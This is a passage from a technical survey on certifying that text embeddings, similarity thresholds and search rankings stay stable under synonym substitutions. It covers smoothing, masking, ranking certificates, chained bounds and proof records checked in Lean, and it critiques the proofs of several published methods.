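Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on fifty examples per task, with an overall error probability of 1 percent. For a face detector, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80 percent overlap between the boxes drawn before and after the change when the permitted change was twice the noise level. On two image-reconstruction tasks, center smoothing gave smaller drift bounds than the general bound for averages, because it uses the outputs found around each input. Each certificate took one to three minutes to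 compute.

The method also works with masks. If a ball contains at least 133 of the query's 190 copy embeddings, at least 96 of them, more than half of the 190, remain inside after any two replacements. The chosen centre is the embedding of one copy, so it already has length 1. But a drift bound of 0.09 would require 133 embeddings to lie within 0.03 of that centre, which is unlikely for fragments as different as "cheap from" and "Paris Monday".

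### From pixels to words

Both Gaussian methods certify against small changes to a continuous input. Applying either to word substitutions requires adding the noise to the word vectors and proving that every permitted text has the same number of tokens and lies within the certified distance.

The required noise can be much larger than the distance between synonyms. Suppose each substitute's vector is at most 0.4 from the original word's. Two replacements then move the input by at most √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. Limiting the averaged embedding's drift to 0.09 with the Lipschitz bound requires σ of about 5. In a word vector with 300 coordinates, such noise has a typical length of 87, more than 200 times the distance between the synonyms, so no ordinary encoder could recover the word.

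Methods that add noise inside the network still need this check. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to hidden layers and masks the words that most influence the prediction. On film reviews, this raised BERT's average accuracy under three attacks from 11.3 to 65.1 percent. The paper's theorem gives a distance around the word vectors within which the label stays the same, but the paper doesn't show that synonyms lie within that distance.

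The distance also appears to be wrong. With noise in only one layer, it should match the standard formula, which the paper also states, but the theorem divides by σ where the formula multiplies by it. At σ = 0.4, one of the paper's settings, this makes the distance 6.25 times too large.

### Smoothing the one score that matters

A system that compares the query with a single document can smooth the similarity score instead of the whole embedding. It scores each masked copy of the query against the document's stored vector and averages the scores. If scores range from −1 to 1, the average can change by up to 2Δ, the same as the bound on the embedding. If they range from 0 to 1, the bound halves to Δ, or 0.195 for the query. The system can ensure this smaller range by replacing each negative score with 0, because this rule depends only on the copy being scored.

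The actual scores give a tighter limit. A copy's score can't go below 0, so the average can't fall below the sum of the scores from copies that hide both changed words, divided by 190. A program can compute this limit for each of the 190 pairs of positions and keep the smallest. If every copy scores 0.5, the limit is 153 × 0.5/190 = 0.403, so the average can fall by at most 0.097.

A median can give an even tighter bound if most copies have similar scores. Kumar and Goldstein mention earlier work that certifies the median output of regression models, and the same idea applies to masked copies. Let the smoothed score be the 95th lowest of the 190 scores. Two replacements can change at most 37 of them, so the new 95th-lowest score can't be below the old 58th-lowest. If the old 95th-lowest and 58th-lowest scores are 0.56 and 0.52, the smoothed score can fall by at most 0.04.

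Sampling also estimates one number more precisely than a vector. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided error of at most 0.059 for an average score between 0 and 1, compared with 0.149 for the averaged vector. However, each document needs its own bound and, with sampling, its own share of α.

### Reading the bound from a deterministic method

Interval methods bound the encoder that the system runs, but the bounds are usually too loose to be useful for a pretrained transformer. When such a method certifies a label, it has usually already computed a box for the layer before the classification head. If that layer is the embedding, computing R from the box takes almost no extra work. Backward methods such as CROWN may start from the margin between two labels and never bound the final embedding. Finding R then requires an upper and a lower bound for each coordinate,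 or 1,536 bounds for an embedding with 768 coordinates.

A network with good label certificates may still have a large R. Certified training rewards a wide margin between labels, but it does not penalize movement in directions that the classification head ignores. A similarity search may depend on those directions. For a search encoder, the training loss should therefore penalize the width of the embedding's box, or the worst-case change in its similarity to relevant documents.

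### Which encoder made the stored vectors?

If the operator computes a drift bound for the smoothed encoder but answers queries with the base encoder, the bound doesn't apply to the embeddings actually used. This is true even if the two encoders agree on the original query, because replacing a word with a synonym may still change the base encoder's embedding sharply.

The query's similarity of 0.84 and its margin of 0.09 also came from the base encoder. Averaging two-word fragments could give a very different score against the same stored vector. The operator can keep the old document vectors, since the bounds hold for any fixed vector, but has to choose a new threshold and retest search quality. The operator can instead re-encode the documents with the smoothed encoder. For a million documents with 1,000 copies each, this takes a billion encoder runs, or about 12 days at 1,000 runs per second.

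Kumar and Goldstein measured the distance between the base and smoothed outputs, which they call the smoothing error. This error grew with the permitted change but stayed well below the certified drift. That is encouraging for their image models but may not carry over to text, because hiding 18 of a query's 20 words is a much more drastic change than adding moderate noise to a picture.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, bound the mismatch directly for images. They compare the smoothed embedding of an altered image with the base embedding of the original. If a is the average cosine similarity between the original's base embedding and those of its noisy copies, then after a change of size d the similarity is at least

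2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + a)/2) − d/σ) − 1,

provided this is positive. With a = 0.9 and d = σ/2, it is at least 0.75. Rescaling the smoothed embedding causes no trouble here, because dividing a positive dot product by a length of at most 1 can only raise it. The same reasoning gives a − 2Δ for masked text. For the query, an average similarity of 0.7 would guarantee only 0.31.

Pretrained encoders are often too sensitive to noise for such bounds to be useful. With σ = 0.25, the image encoder CLIP had a certified similarity above 0.5 for only 0.1 percent of images at a change of size 0.25. Xia and colleagues raised this share to 63 percent, without changing CLIP, by adding a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the encoder's output. These figures rely on 10,000 noisy copies per image. In separate tests on models that answer questions about images, they averaged over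 only eight copies, so those results show resistance to particular attacks, not certified robustness.

### Training a stable encoder without a certificate

Another option is to train the encoder to resist changes while keeping its embeddings compatible with the original encoder's. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) do this for CLIP's text encoder, which places captions in the same vector space as images. During training, they search for a damaging character change, then pull the altered caption's embedding towards the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered caption. This lets the new encoder replace the original without retraining the rest of the system.

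To find each change, the method tries a space at 50 random positions, picks the most damaging one and tries 50 random characters there. On AG-News, accuracy under a stronger one-character attack rose from 44.5 to about 63 percent. In an image search test where an attacker could change two characters of the query, the right image came first for 40.2 percent of queries, compared with 30.7 percent for the ordinary encoder. On unaltered queries, the figure fell from 49.1 to 48.7 percent.

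This training gives no certificate, because the search may miss more damaging changes and nothing bounds how far a new query's embedding can move. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also left out word substitutions because they often change the meaning. To prove a limit on that movement for two synonym replacements in the 20-word query, the operator could train an encoder this way and then run all 12,321 variants through it.

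## Passing the bound to thresholds, rankings and rules

A drift bound R limits how far an embedding can move. A later step can rely on it if four conditions hold:

1. The certificate's substitution set contains every text that the later step has to withstand.
2. The certificate describes the encoder that produced the embedding, including any smoothing and scaling.
3. The certificate and the later step measure distance in the same way.
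4. R is smaller than the margin of the later step.

Different distance measures are easy to mix up. Koomullil, for example, uses the squared distance. A bound of 0.01 on the squared distance allows a movement of 0.1, which is more than the query's margin of 0.09. A bound of 0.01 on each of 768 coordinates allows a movement of 0.28.

### Thresholds

When the query changes from x to x′, its similarity to a stored vector v changes by the dot product of v with the embedding's movement. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. If v has length 1, this gives

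|E(x′)·v − E(x)·v| = |(E(x′) − E(x))·v| ≤ ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ × ‖v‖ ≤ R.

A document with similarity s therefore stays accepted if s − R is at least the threshold, and stays rejected if s + R is below it. With R = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.75, documents at 0.80 or above stay accepted, documents below 0.70 stay rejected, and those in between are undecided. The system can apply this test to every stored document without running the encoder again.

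The bound of 0.39 from averaging two-word copies can't certify any acceptance, because a document would need a similarity of 1.14, which is impossible. It could only certify rejections, for documents with a similarity below 0.36. It also fails the second condition, because it applies to the smoothed encoder.

An R below 0.09 for the base encoder would settle the example. Running the encoder on all 12,321 variants gives the smallest valid R. It also gives the exact range of the similarity to this document, which may settle the example even if R doesn't.

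The limit of 0.09 is stricter than necessary if the encoder scales every output to length 1. For the similarity to fall by the full R, the embedding would have to move in exactly the opposite direction to v, and at a similarity of 0.84 a small movement of this kind would make it shorter than 1. With both embeddings at length 1, a movement of R turns the embedding by an angle of 2 arcsin(R/2). The query is 32.9 degrees from the document, and the threshold corresponds to 41.4 degrees, so a turn of 8.5 degrees is safe. This allows an R of up to 0.149. In general, a document with similarity s stays above a threshold t if

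R ≤ 2 sin(½(arccos t − arccos s)).

The improvement is larger at high similarities. For a similarity of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.90, the permitted R rises from 0.05 to 0.133. The formula doesn't apply if the system leaves the smoothed embedding shorter than unit length.

If the document's wording can also change, its embedding has its own drift bound, which is added to the query's. A query drift of 0.05 and a document drift of 0.05 total 0.10, which exceeds the margin of 0.09.

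### Rankings

A ranking depends on the differences between scores. Suppose document u scores higher than document v. The gap between them is E(x)·(u − v), and by the same inequality it changes by at most R × ‖u − v‖. The order therefore can't change if

R < gap / ‖u − v‖.

If the score gap is 0.10 and the distance between the documents is 0.6, R can be as large as 0.167. A cruder rule assumes one score could fall by R while the other rises by R, so it requires the gap to exceed 2R and limits R to 0.05. This can happen only if the two document vectors point in opposite directions. Documents that are candidates for the same position are usually similar, so a change in the query moves both scores by nearly the same amount.

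Geometrically, the quotient is the distance from the query's embedding to the plane halfway between the two documents' embeddings. Pautov and colleagues used the same kind of boundary between the prototypes of two classes.

To guarantee that the same ten documents stay in the top ten, a program has to compare each of them with every document outside. The crude rule makes this much faster by ruling out most of the outside documents. If R is 0.05, no document that scores more than 0.10 below the tenth can get in, so the program only needs the distances for the few outside documents above that cutoff. Guaranteeing the order within the top ten as well takes nine more comparisons, one for each adjacent pair. These guarantees hold only if the system searches exactly. Many vector databases use approximate search, which can miss a document even when its score is high enough.

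*RetrievalGuard* (2022) passes an embedding bound to a ranking in this way for images. It averages the embeddings of noisy copies, as Pautov and colleagues do, and then computes how much the image can change before a different stored image could become the nearest. If no embedding is longer than F and the nearest image leads by a margin d, the certified distance is

2σ Φ⁻¹(½ + d/(8F)),

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. This formula lets the embedding move by d/2, as in the crude rule. Using the distance between the two stored images could therefore extend the certificate at no extra sampling cost.

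### When the documents change

Search engines often face the reverse problem, in which the query stays the same and website owners rewrite their pages to rank higher. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced CertDR, a defence for this case, in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. The attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms from a table, but only in documents ranked below position K.

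CertDR averages each document's relevance score, a number from 0 to 1, over copies with random synonyms. SAFER's overlap argument then limits how much an attack can raise a document's average. If o is this limit, the top K are safe when

score at position K − score at position K + 1 − largest o below position K > 0.

The gap has to exceed only one shift rather than two, because the top documents' scores can't fall. The formula is still stricter than it needs to be, since the document with the largest o may be far down the list. Suppose the tenth document scores 0.60, the eleventh scores 0.50 with o = 0.05, and the ninetieth scores 0.10 with o = 0.30. The formula gives −0.20, so CertDR does not certify the ranking. Bounding each document separately shows that neither the eleventh nor the ninetieth can score above 0.55.

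Wu and colleagues tested CertDR on 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches, with 100 candidates per query. The table shows the share of queries certified with BERT as the ranking model. The full documents average 1,129 words and the passages 58.

| Protected positions | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| Top 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Top 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
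| Top 20 | 0% | 3.0% |

Sampling explains part of this decline. With 1,000 copies per document, CertDR allows 0.086 for sampling error. Since scores run from 0 to 1, at most eleven neighbouring pairs in a list of 100 can be that far apart. For most values of K, a certificate is therefore impossible whatever synonyms the table contains. The allowance also seems too small. It matches Hoeffding's inequality for two scores at 95 percent confidence, but any of the 90 documents below the top ten could have a true average above its estimate. An allowance that covered all of them would be about 0.12.

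Smoothing also makes the ranker less accurate. On the full documents, it lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, counting only the top ten) from 0.443 to 0.364, or to 0.226 if the model had not trained on altered documents.

In a test with an actual synonym attack on full documents, 96.7 percent of the attacked documents rose in the ordinary ranking and 40.0 percent rose in CertDR's. This doesn't contradict the certificates, because a rise from position 60 to 40 counts as a success for the attacker without violating a certificate. But the comparison is weak because the 40.0 percent covers only the certified queries, which were 3 percent of 200, or six queries.

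#### RobustMask

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker replace up to R words of a lower-ranked document with any words, not just those in a synonym table (here R is a number of words, not a drift). The method averages the relevance score over copies of the document with most words masked. *RobustMask* reports certifying the top ten for 58 percent of queries, compared with 9.5 percent for CertDR. It also reports certifying over 20 percent of top-ten candidates when up to 30 percent of the words change.

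These certificates lack a valid proof. The masking argument limits the change in the average score to Δ, the share of masked copies that show a changed word. *RobustMask* multiplies Δ by the document's average score, a shortcut like RanMASK's, and by the probability of drawing one particular mask. The second factor is unjustified because Δ already sums the probabilities of all the masks that leave a changed word visible.

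A two-word document shows the error in the published theorem. Each copy shows one of the words, and the ranker gives a score of 1 to any copy that shows "cheap" and 0 to all others. If neither word is "cheap", the average score is 0. Replacing one of them with "cheap" raises the average to ½, but the theorem limits the rise to ¼.

The error is far larger in longer texts. A 58-word passage with six words visible has about 40 million possible masks, so the theorem divides the permitted rise by 40 million. Applied as written, the theorem would certify almost any lead, even if the attacker replaced every word. The reported rates are lower than this would give, so the program probably computed something other than the stated bound.

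With the correct bound, certifying the top ten requires a score gap between the tenth and eleventh passages of more than 0.10 for one changed word and more than 0.89 for 17 changed words, about 30 percent of the passage. Hardly any ranking will have a gap of 0.89 there.

Masking does seem to work as an ordinary defence. On a set of web searches from 2019, masking 60 percent of the words lowered the synonym attack's success rate against a BERT ranker from 78.6 to 33.3 percent. On MS MARCO passages, the accuracy measure described above fell only from 0.343 to 0.341, compared with 0.319 for CertDR.

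### Several steps in a row

Embeddings often pass through several steps before the system makes a decision. A step has gain g if its output never moves by more than g times the movement of its input, and margin m if its own decision stays the same for any input movement below m. If the input of the first step moves by ε, the input of the second moves by at most g₁ε, and the input of the third by at most g₁g₂ε. All the decisions stay the same if

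ε < m₁, g₁ε < m₂, g₁g₂ε < m₃, and so on.

Dividing each step's margin by the product of the earlier gains gives the largest ε that step tolerates. The smallest of these values is the budget for the whole chain.

For example, suppose a system compresses each embedding with a layer that can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5, and compares the result with a stored vector of length 1. If the margin after compression is 0.09, the budget for drift before compression is 0.09 / 1.5 = 0.06. A drift bound of 0.05 passes because it becomes 0.075 after compression, which is within the margin, while a bound of 0.07 becomes 0.105 and fails.

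The threshold converts the similarity into "accept" or "reject". If the drift is below the margin, this label is the same for every permitted text. The gain is then 0, and any later step that depends only on the label does not change either. Without the certificate, a threshold is the least stable part of the chain, since a tiny change in similarity across 0.75 reverses the label.

Koomullil gives an example with seven steps, whose gains are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 and whose margins are 0.12, 50, 3, 0.08, 0.77, 1 and 1. Because the second gain is 0, no movement gets past the second step. Only the first two margins matter, so the budget is 0.12, even though the fourth margin is smaller.

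The budget is 0.12 in this example because Koomullil sets the first margin to the encoder's largest measured drift under harmless paraphrases. A less stable encoder that drifted by 0.30 under the same paraphrases would get a budget of 0.30. The guarantee would still be true, because the second step tolerates far more. The budget therefore doesn't show how much drift the decision tolerates. To find that, an operator should use only the margins of the steps after the encoder, and then compare the result with the measured drift.

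#### Paths around a certified label

A fixed label stops the drift from reaching later steps only if those steps use nothing else that the substitutions changed. Suppose the system passes on both the label "accept" and the similarity, and a later step adds the similarity to the document's recency score. The substitutions may still have lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.79 without changing the label, so the later step needs its own check against this change.

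When a language model answers questions from retrieved documents, a certificate may prove that every wording of the query retrieves the same documents in the same order. But the language model usually reads the query as well, so its answer can still change with the wording.

#### Errors that enter along the way

Some steps add errors of their own, for example by rounding vectors to save memory. An error introduced at one step is multiplied by at most the gains of the later steps. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) uses this to compare a transformer with a copy rebuilt block by block. If block i of the copy is off by at most εᵢ, the final outputs differ by at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the gains of all later blocks. With three blocks, each with an error of at most 0.01 and a gain of 2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. Andric measured the errors on particular prompts, so the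 bound is guaranteed for other inputs only if the errors are no larger there.

Each rounding error counts twice in a drift bound, because the system rounds once for the original text and once for the altered one. If rounding moves the query's embedding by up to 0.005, a drift bound of 0.085 becomes 0.095, which exceeds the margin of 0.09.

### Composing bounds or smoothing the whole check

An operator can smooth the whole check, letting the masked copies vote "accept" or "reject", instead of bounding the embedding and then applying the threshold rule. This is often tighter. With two visible words per copy, the drift bound of 0.39 was useless, but 133 of the 190 votes are enough for a certificate. If every copy has a similarity of 0.80 to the document, all 190 vote "accept", and no two replacements can overturn the result. Each vote counts equally however narrowly the copy passed, whereas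 a drift bound has to fit within a margin of 0.05.

Averaging the scores can certify a text that voting can't when the passing copies score well above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and each of 20 copies shows a different word. If 11 copies score 1.00 and nine score 0.74, replacing two words could cut the "accept" votes from 11 to nine and lose the majority. The average score is 0.883. If scores can't go below 0, changing two copies can lower the average by at most 0.10, so it stays above the threshold.

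A drift bound has the advantage that it isn't tied to one document or threshold:

| What changes | Drift bound and threshold rule | Smoothing the whole check |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Compare R with the new margin | Count the votes again |
| The document | Compute one similarity | Compare every copy with the new document |
| The encoder | Compute a new R | Encode every copy again |
| The number of documents, with sampling | One error probability covers them all | Each document needs its own share of α |

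A system that keeps the embeddings of the copies can recount the votes for a new threshold without rerunning the encoder. But an operator who uses the sampled votes to pick a threshold at which the document passes can't claim the original confidence. To certify the result at the new threshold, the operator needs fresh copies or a bound that holds for all thresholds at once.

Smoothing the whole check makes sense for a few fixed, important decisions, such as whether a filter blocks a message. For a search system with millions of documents, a drift bound is much more practical if anyone can make it small enough.

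### Rules that combine several outputs

A rule that depends on several labels can have a fixed result even if some of the labels are uncertain. Suppose a system shows a document only if its similarity passes the threshold and a classifier labels the query a flight search. If a certificate proves that the label is always "not a flight search", the system never shows the document, whatever the similarity. A program can work this out by marking each condition true, false or unknown. This method is sound, but it can return unknown when the result is fixed. For example, "A or not A" evaluates to unknown when A is unknown, although it is always true.

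When the rule works with probabilities, bounding each input separately causes a similar loss. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study a driving system that should brake for a red light or a car in front. Two neural networks estimate the probabilities of these conditions and of each action from a camera image. The probability that the system obeys the rule is

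brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front).

A verifier might bound the four probabilities at 0.6 to 0.9 for braking, 0.1 to 0.4 for accelerating, 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light and 0.1 to 0.2 for a car. Combining these ranges gives a result between 0.648 and 1.152, although no probability can exceed 1. If the network's probabilities for braking and accelerating always add up to 1, the true range is 0.792 to 0.963, but that relationship is lost when each probability has its own range.

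The extreme values of such a formula always occur at the ends of the input ranges, so an exact search over n inputs may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints. Manginas and colleagues avoid this by attaching the formula to the networks as extra layers and running interval bound propagation through the combined network. This scales exponentially better than using a solver for the logical part, but it can give looser bounds. Treating the system as one network doesn't by itself restore the lost relationship, though linear bounds could keep part of it.

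#### Sensing and reasoning

Logical knowledge can also make a system more robust. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) connects several classifiers to a reasoning step that encodes how their outputs should fit together. If a permitted change to the input moves each classifier's confidence by at most C_S, and confidence changes of that size move the final probability by at most C_E, then no permitted change to the input can move the final probability by more than C_E.

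The main reasoning step used by Yang and colleagues is a Markov logic network, a set of weighted rules. Each way of making the statements true or false gets a weight, which is lower if that combination breaks rules. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the combinations in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all combinations. Both totals depend on the same confidences, so maximizing the first and minimizing the second separately would use contradictory values. Yang and colleagues add terms that penalize the contradiction. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, and a program searches for penalties that make the bound tight. Computing the totals is extremely hard for large sets of rules, so the method assumes that the set is small or has a convenient structure.

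The text experiment used 4,810 news articles about nine companies. Three BERT classifiers extracted a stock's closing price, its percentage change and whether it had risen or fallen. The rules required the prices on two successive days to agree with the reported change. If an attack makes the system pick a wrong price, that price will usually conflict with the other outputs. The table shows the proportion of cases in which the result was provably correct.

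| Largest drop in confidence | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 94.7% |
| 0.9 | 58.8% | 38.4% |

Without rules, the system found the right price in 91.3 percent of unaltered cases. The certified share is higher than that in two of the rows, so the certified shares can't measure the same thing. They probably count each number in an article separately, including those that the classifier correctly labels as not the price.

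The certificates also start from changes in the classifiers' confidences rather than changes in the words. Yang and colleagues lowered the confidence of each classifier's top choice directly, so their experiment doesn't show how much rewording an article could lower it. Smoothing could provide that limit. If each classifier averages its confidence over copies of the article with random synonyms, SAFER's argument bounds how much rewording can change the average. In the earlier three-word example, C_S would be 0.188.

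Rules help most when an attack reaches only some of the classifiers. In an image experiment with 25 classifiers for apes, monkeys and lemurs, when the attacker could alter the input of a tenth of the classifiers, the certified share was 85.0 percent with rules and 53.1 percent without them. When the attacker could alter the input of half, the shares were 60.3 and 52.4 percent. Replacing a word in an article changes the input of every classifier that reads it, so text is closer to the second case, where rules help less.

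### Steps with random outputs

Gains and margins don't suit a step whose output varies between runs, such as a language model that writes code. For such steps, Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two probability distributions in the probability of any event. If one wording of a request leads to a working program 60 percent of the time and another does so 55 percent of the time, the distance is at least 0.05.

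Exact wording usually doesn't matter, so each interface between two steps has a declared equivalence. For example, two programs might count as the same if they always return the same results. A step's defect is the largest distance between its output distributions for any two equivalent inputs, counting equivalent outputs as the same. The final distance is at most the initial distance plus the sum of all defects. If two requests start 0.02 apart and the next two steps have defects of 0.03 and 0.01, the probability of any final result differs by at most 0.06 between the two requests.

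The defects add up without being amplified because random processing can't increase the total variation distance. If two distributions share 98 percent of their probability at the start, the same process acts on that part in both cases, so only the other 2 percent can lead to different results.

This guarantee is weaker than one that fixes the decision, because it only limits how often results differ across many runs, and any single run may still differ. The limit of 0.06 also holds only if every sampled bound behind it is correct, and the error probabilities of those bounds add up separately.

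Two certificates can be combined only if they use the same definition of equivalence for the output passed between them. For example, a retrieval certificate may guarantee the same ten documents in any order, while the certificate for the next step holds only if the order is fixed. Even if both certificates are correct, combining them proves nothing about the final output.

Priami tested the theory on a small sorting task with six programs and 121 inputs. In one altered request, 5 percent of the probability went to a different task, sorting a list in place instead of returning a sorted copy. The distance shrank at each step, as the theory allows, from 0.05 for the task to 0.0275 for the programs and 0.005 for the final verdicts. Priami set the probabilities by hand and did not use a language model.

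Measuring a defect in a real model would take many runs. Priami's formula gives about 30,000 runs per request to estimate the distance between two requests to within 0.05, with five kinds of output and 95 percent confidence. That covers only one pair of wordings, but the defect is the maximum distance over all equivalent pairs. Comparing the original 20-word query with each of its 12,320 variants would take about 77,000 runs per text, or nearly a billion in total.

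## Recording the bound so that a program can check it

Often one program computes a drift bound and another uses it. For example, a batch job might compute the bound, and a search service might compare it with a margin weeks later. If the record contains only "R = 0.08", the service can't determine which query, encoder or substitution set the number belongs to. A sensitivity witness records enough information for a later program to confirm that the bound applies and, where possible, that it is correct.

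### What the witness contains

Suppose someone runs all 12,321 variants of the 20-word query through the base encoder and finds a drift bound of 0.08. The witness could contain the following:

| Field | Entry for the query | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The 20 words, exactly as encoded | A service applies the bound to a similar query |
| Substitution set | Hash of the synonym table, at most two replacements | A service assumes that the bound covers three |
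| Encoder | Hashes of the weights and tokenizer, and all settings | An update changes the embeddings but not the bound |
| Metric | Euclidean distance, after scaling to length 1 | A service mistakes a squared distance for a distance |
| Bound | 0.08, rounded up | The bound is slightly too small |
| Method | Every variant encoded, with the program's version | Nobody knows how to repeat the calculation |
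| Error probability | 0 | A later step treats a sampled bound as certain |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The tokenizer needs its own hash because the same weights produce different embeddings if the text is split differently. The settings include any fixed words that the system adds before each query.

The witness should also record whether its number is a drift or a tolerance. Koomullil points out that a smaller drift is better but a larger tolerance is better, and recommends separate fields or a label. A program that treated one as the other would rate the least stable encoder highest. He also proposes a summary record for each language model answer, with hashes for the model version and the prompt template. This record has no field for the tokenizer or the error probability, so both would have to be added to record a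 smoothing result.

Matching hashes show that the witness belongs to a particular model file. They don't show that a remote server is running that file.

### What a checker can recompute

How much a checker can confirm depends on the method and on whether it has the encoder.

| Method | What the checker can recompute | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding every variant | All the embeddings, or only the distances if it lacks the encoder | Without the encoder, that each vector belongs to its text |
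| Intervals or linear bounds | The whole calculation, or only the last comparison if it lacks the weights | The propagation rules and the code that applies them |
| Averaging masked embeddings | R, from three whole numbers | That the system averages as declared, over embeddings no longer than 1 |
| Voting over all 190 masked copies | Every vote, or only the total if it lacks the encoder | Without the encoder, the votes |
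| Voting over sampled copies | The confidence bound and the shift, from the counts | That the sampling was random and no attempts are missing |

The simplest way to check the first method is often to repeat the work. Storing the 12,321 embeddings, at 768 numbers each, takes about 38 megabytes, while encoding the texts again takes about 12 seconds. Anyone who has the weights can also easily recompute interval and linear bounds. Checking is harder for someone who lacks the model, doesn't have the resources to repeat the work or doesn't trust the certifying program.

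### A certificate in Lean

Koomullil divides a system at what he calls a trust boundary. The models that process language are below it, and he takes their outputs as given. Calculations on those outputs, such as distances and comparisons, are above it. He writes these calculations in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Lean's kernel accepts proofs that contain "sorry", a placeholder for any missing proof, so a certificate can pass the kernel with parts unproved. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore requires a second check. Lean can list every assumption that a proof depends on, and the checker rejects the certificate if the list contains "sorry" or anything else outside a permitted set.

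The embedding certificate contains a text, a list of harmless variants, a list of variants with a different meaning, the embeddings of all of them, and a number R². Lean checks that every harmless variant's squared distance from the original is at most R². Working with squares avoids square roots, so every number can be an exact fraction. For the query, R² is 0.0064, which is less than the squared margin of 0.0081, so the document passes.

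The main theorem is the threshold bound from the previous section in squared form. If e is the original embedding, e′ the embedding of any harmless variant on the list and d any stored vector of length at most 1, then

(e·d − e′·d)² ≤ R².

The certificate therefore works for documents stored after the program created it. Koomullil estimates that rechecking a certificate takes under a tenth of a second, assuming a list of about 50 variants with 1,000 numbers each. The query's full set has about 190 times as many numbers.

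#### The named assumptions

Lean lists three assumptions behind this theorem, besides the standard built-in ones. The first is that the harmless variants really preserve the meaning and the others change it. No proof can establish this, so Koomullil asks operators to test it against human judgments every quarter. The other two are textbook facts about vectors that his program assumes instead of proving: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the rule (u − v)·w = u·w − v·w.

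The second rule appears to be false as he wrote it. The program stores vectors as lists of any length, and its subtraction stops at the end of the shorter list. If the inner product does the same, the rule fails when u is an empty list and v and w each contain only the number 1, because the left side is 0 and the right side is −1. The theorem then fails too. An original embedding of (1) and an empty variant have a computed distance of 0, but their similarities to a document whose embedding is (1) are 1 and 0.

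This doesn't affect a list in which every vector has 768 numbers. It matters if the program that creates certificates is faulty or dishonest, which is the case the checker is meant to guard against. Lean can prove anything from a false assumption, and the second check would accept the resulting proof because the rule is on the permitted list. Requiring all vectors to have the same length would fix this, and both facts could then be proved in Lean.

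#### Which text belongs to which vector?

The record links texts to embeddings only by requiring the two lists to have the same number of entries. Someone could put 25 paraphrases next to 25 copies of the original embedding, and Lean would accept a drift bound close to zero.

Koomullil deals with this outside Lean. The operator records the encoder's responses along with hashes of the model version and the tokenizer, so an auditor can repeat the arithmetic without calling the encoder. This catches later changes to the record, but it can't show that the encoder ever returned the recorded vectors. To check that, the auditor has to encode at least some of the texts again. If one of 25 vectors is wrong, a random check of five texts has only a 20 percent chance of finding it, so it is better to encode all 25.

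### Does a smoothing bound fit?

Koomullil writes that smoothing certificates can serve as "drop-in sensitivity witnesses" in his framework, but none of the 22 types of certificate he compiled in Lean uses them this way. The embedding certificate can't hold a smoothing bound as it stands, because it requires a list of embeddings. Masking covers all 475 billion variants of the query with two changed words, which is too many to list. The embedding certificate also has no field for an error probability. Another of the 22 types covers sampling bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality, so some of the necessary parts already exist.

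A record designed for masking could be very small. Someone would first prove in Lean that if two texts of n words differ in r positions and each copy shows k words, their averaged embeddings are at most 2Δ apart. The witness for a particular text would then need only n, k and r. For the query, n = 20, k = 2 and r = 2, from which Lean could compute R = 37/95, or about 0.39. The checker would not need the weights or a list of synonyms, but it would have to assume that the system averages over all 190 masks. The bound is still far too large for a margin of 0.09.

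### What the composition theorem leaves open

Koomullil also has a theorem for systems with several steps. It computes a budget from the chain of gains and margins in the previous section, and guarantees that the final decision stays the same for any change smaller than that budget. Lean has checked the proof for two steps, but the proof for any number of steps is only on paper.

The theorem starts from how far the embedding moves, so someone still has to show that a rewording moves it by less than the budget. Koomullil's certificate shows this only for the texts on its list. He acknowledges that covering other texts would require a separate limit on how fast the encoder's output can change.

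Suppose the list has 25 paraphrases, none of which moves the query's embedding by more than 0.07. The certificate is valid and the margin is 0.09. A user then writes a 26th paraphrase that moves the embedding by 0.21 and lowers the similarity to 0.71, so the system rejects the document. This doesn't contradict the certificate or the theorem, because neither applies to the new paraphrase. Koomullil describes his result as a guarantee against every adversary whose changes stay within the budget, but an adversary chooses the words, and those words can move the embedding by more than 0.09.

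In his seven-step example, the budget of 0.12 is only the encoder's measured drift. Leaving out the encoder's margin doesn't give a sensible budget either, because the next margin is 50. Two embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so a margin of 50 would mean that no query could change the outcome. The 50 may be a number of paraphrases, which would have to be converted to a distance before the theorem could use it.

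The inequality that would settle the matter has the encoder on one side and the later steps on the other. If the encoder is step 1, the requirement is

largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ in S(x) < smallest mᵢ / (g₂ × … × gᵢ₋₁) over all i ≥ 2.

For i = 2, the condition has no gains to divide by. The left side is the drift bound R for the whole substitution set. A more sensitive encoder makes R larger, so the condition is harder to satisfy. The right side depends only on what happens after the encoder. For the query, the right side is 0.09, so a witness with R = 0.08 passes. If S(x) is a list of 25 paraphrases, the conclusion is valid for those 25 and the original.

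### Was the sampling honest?

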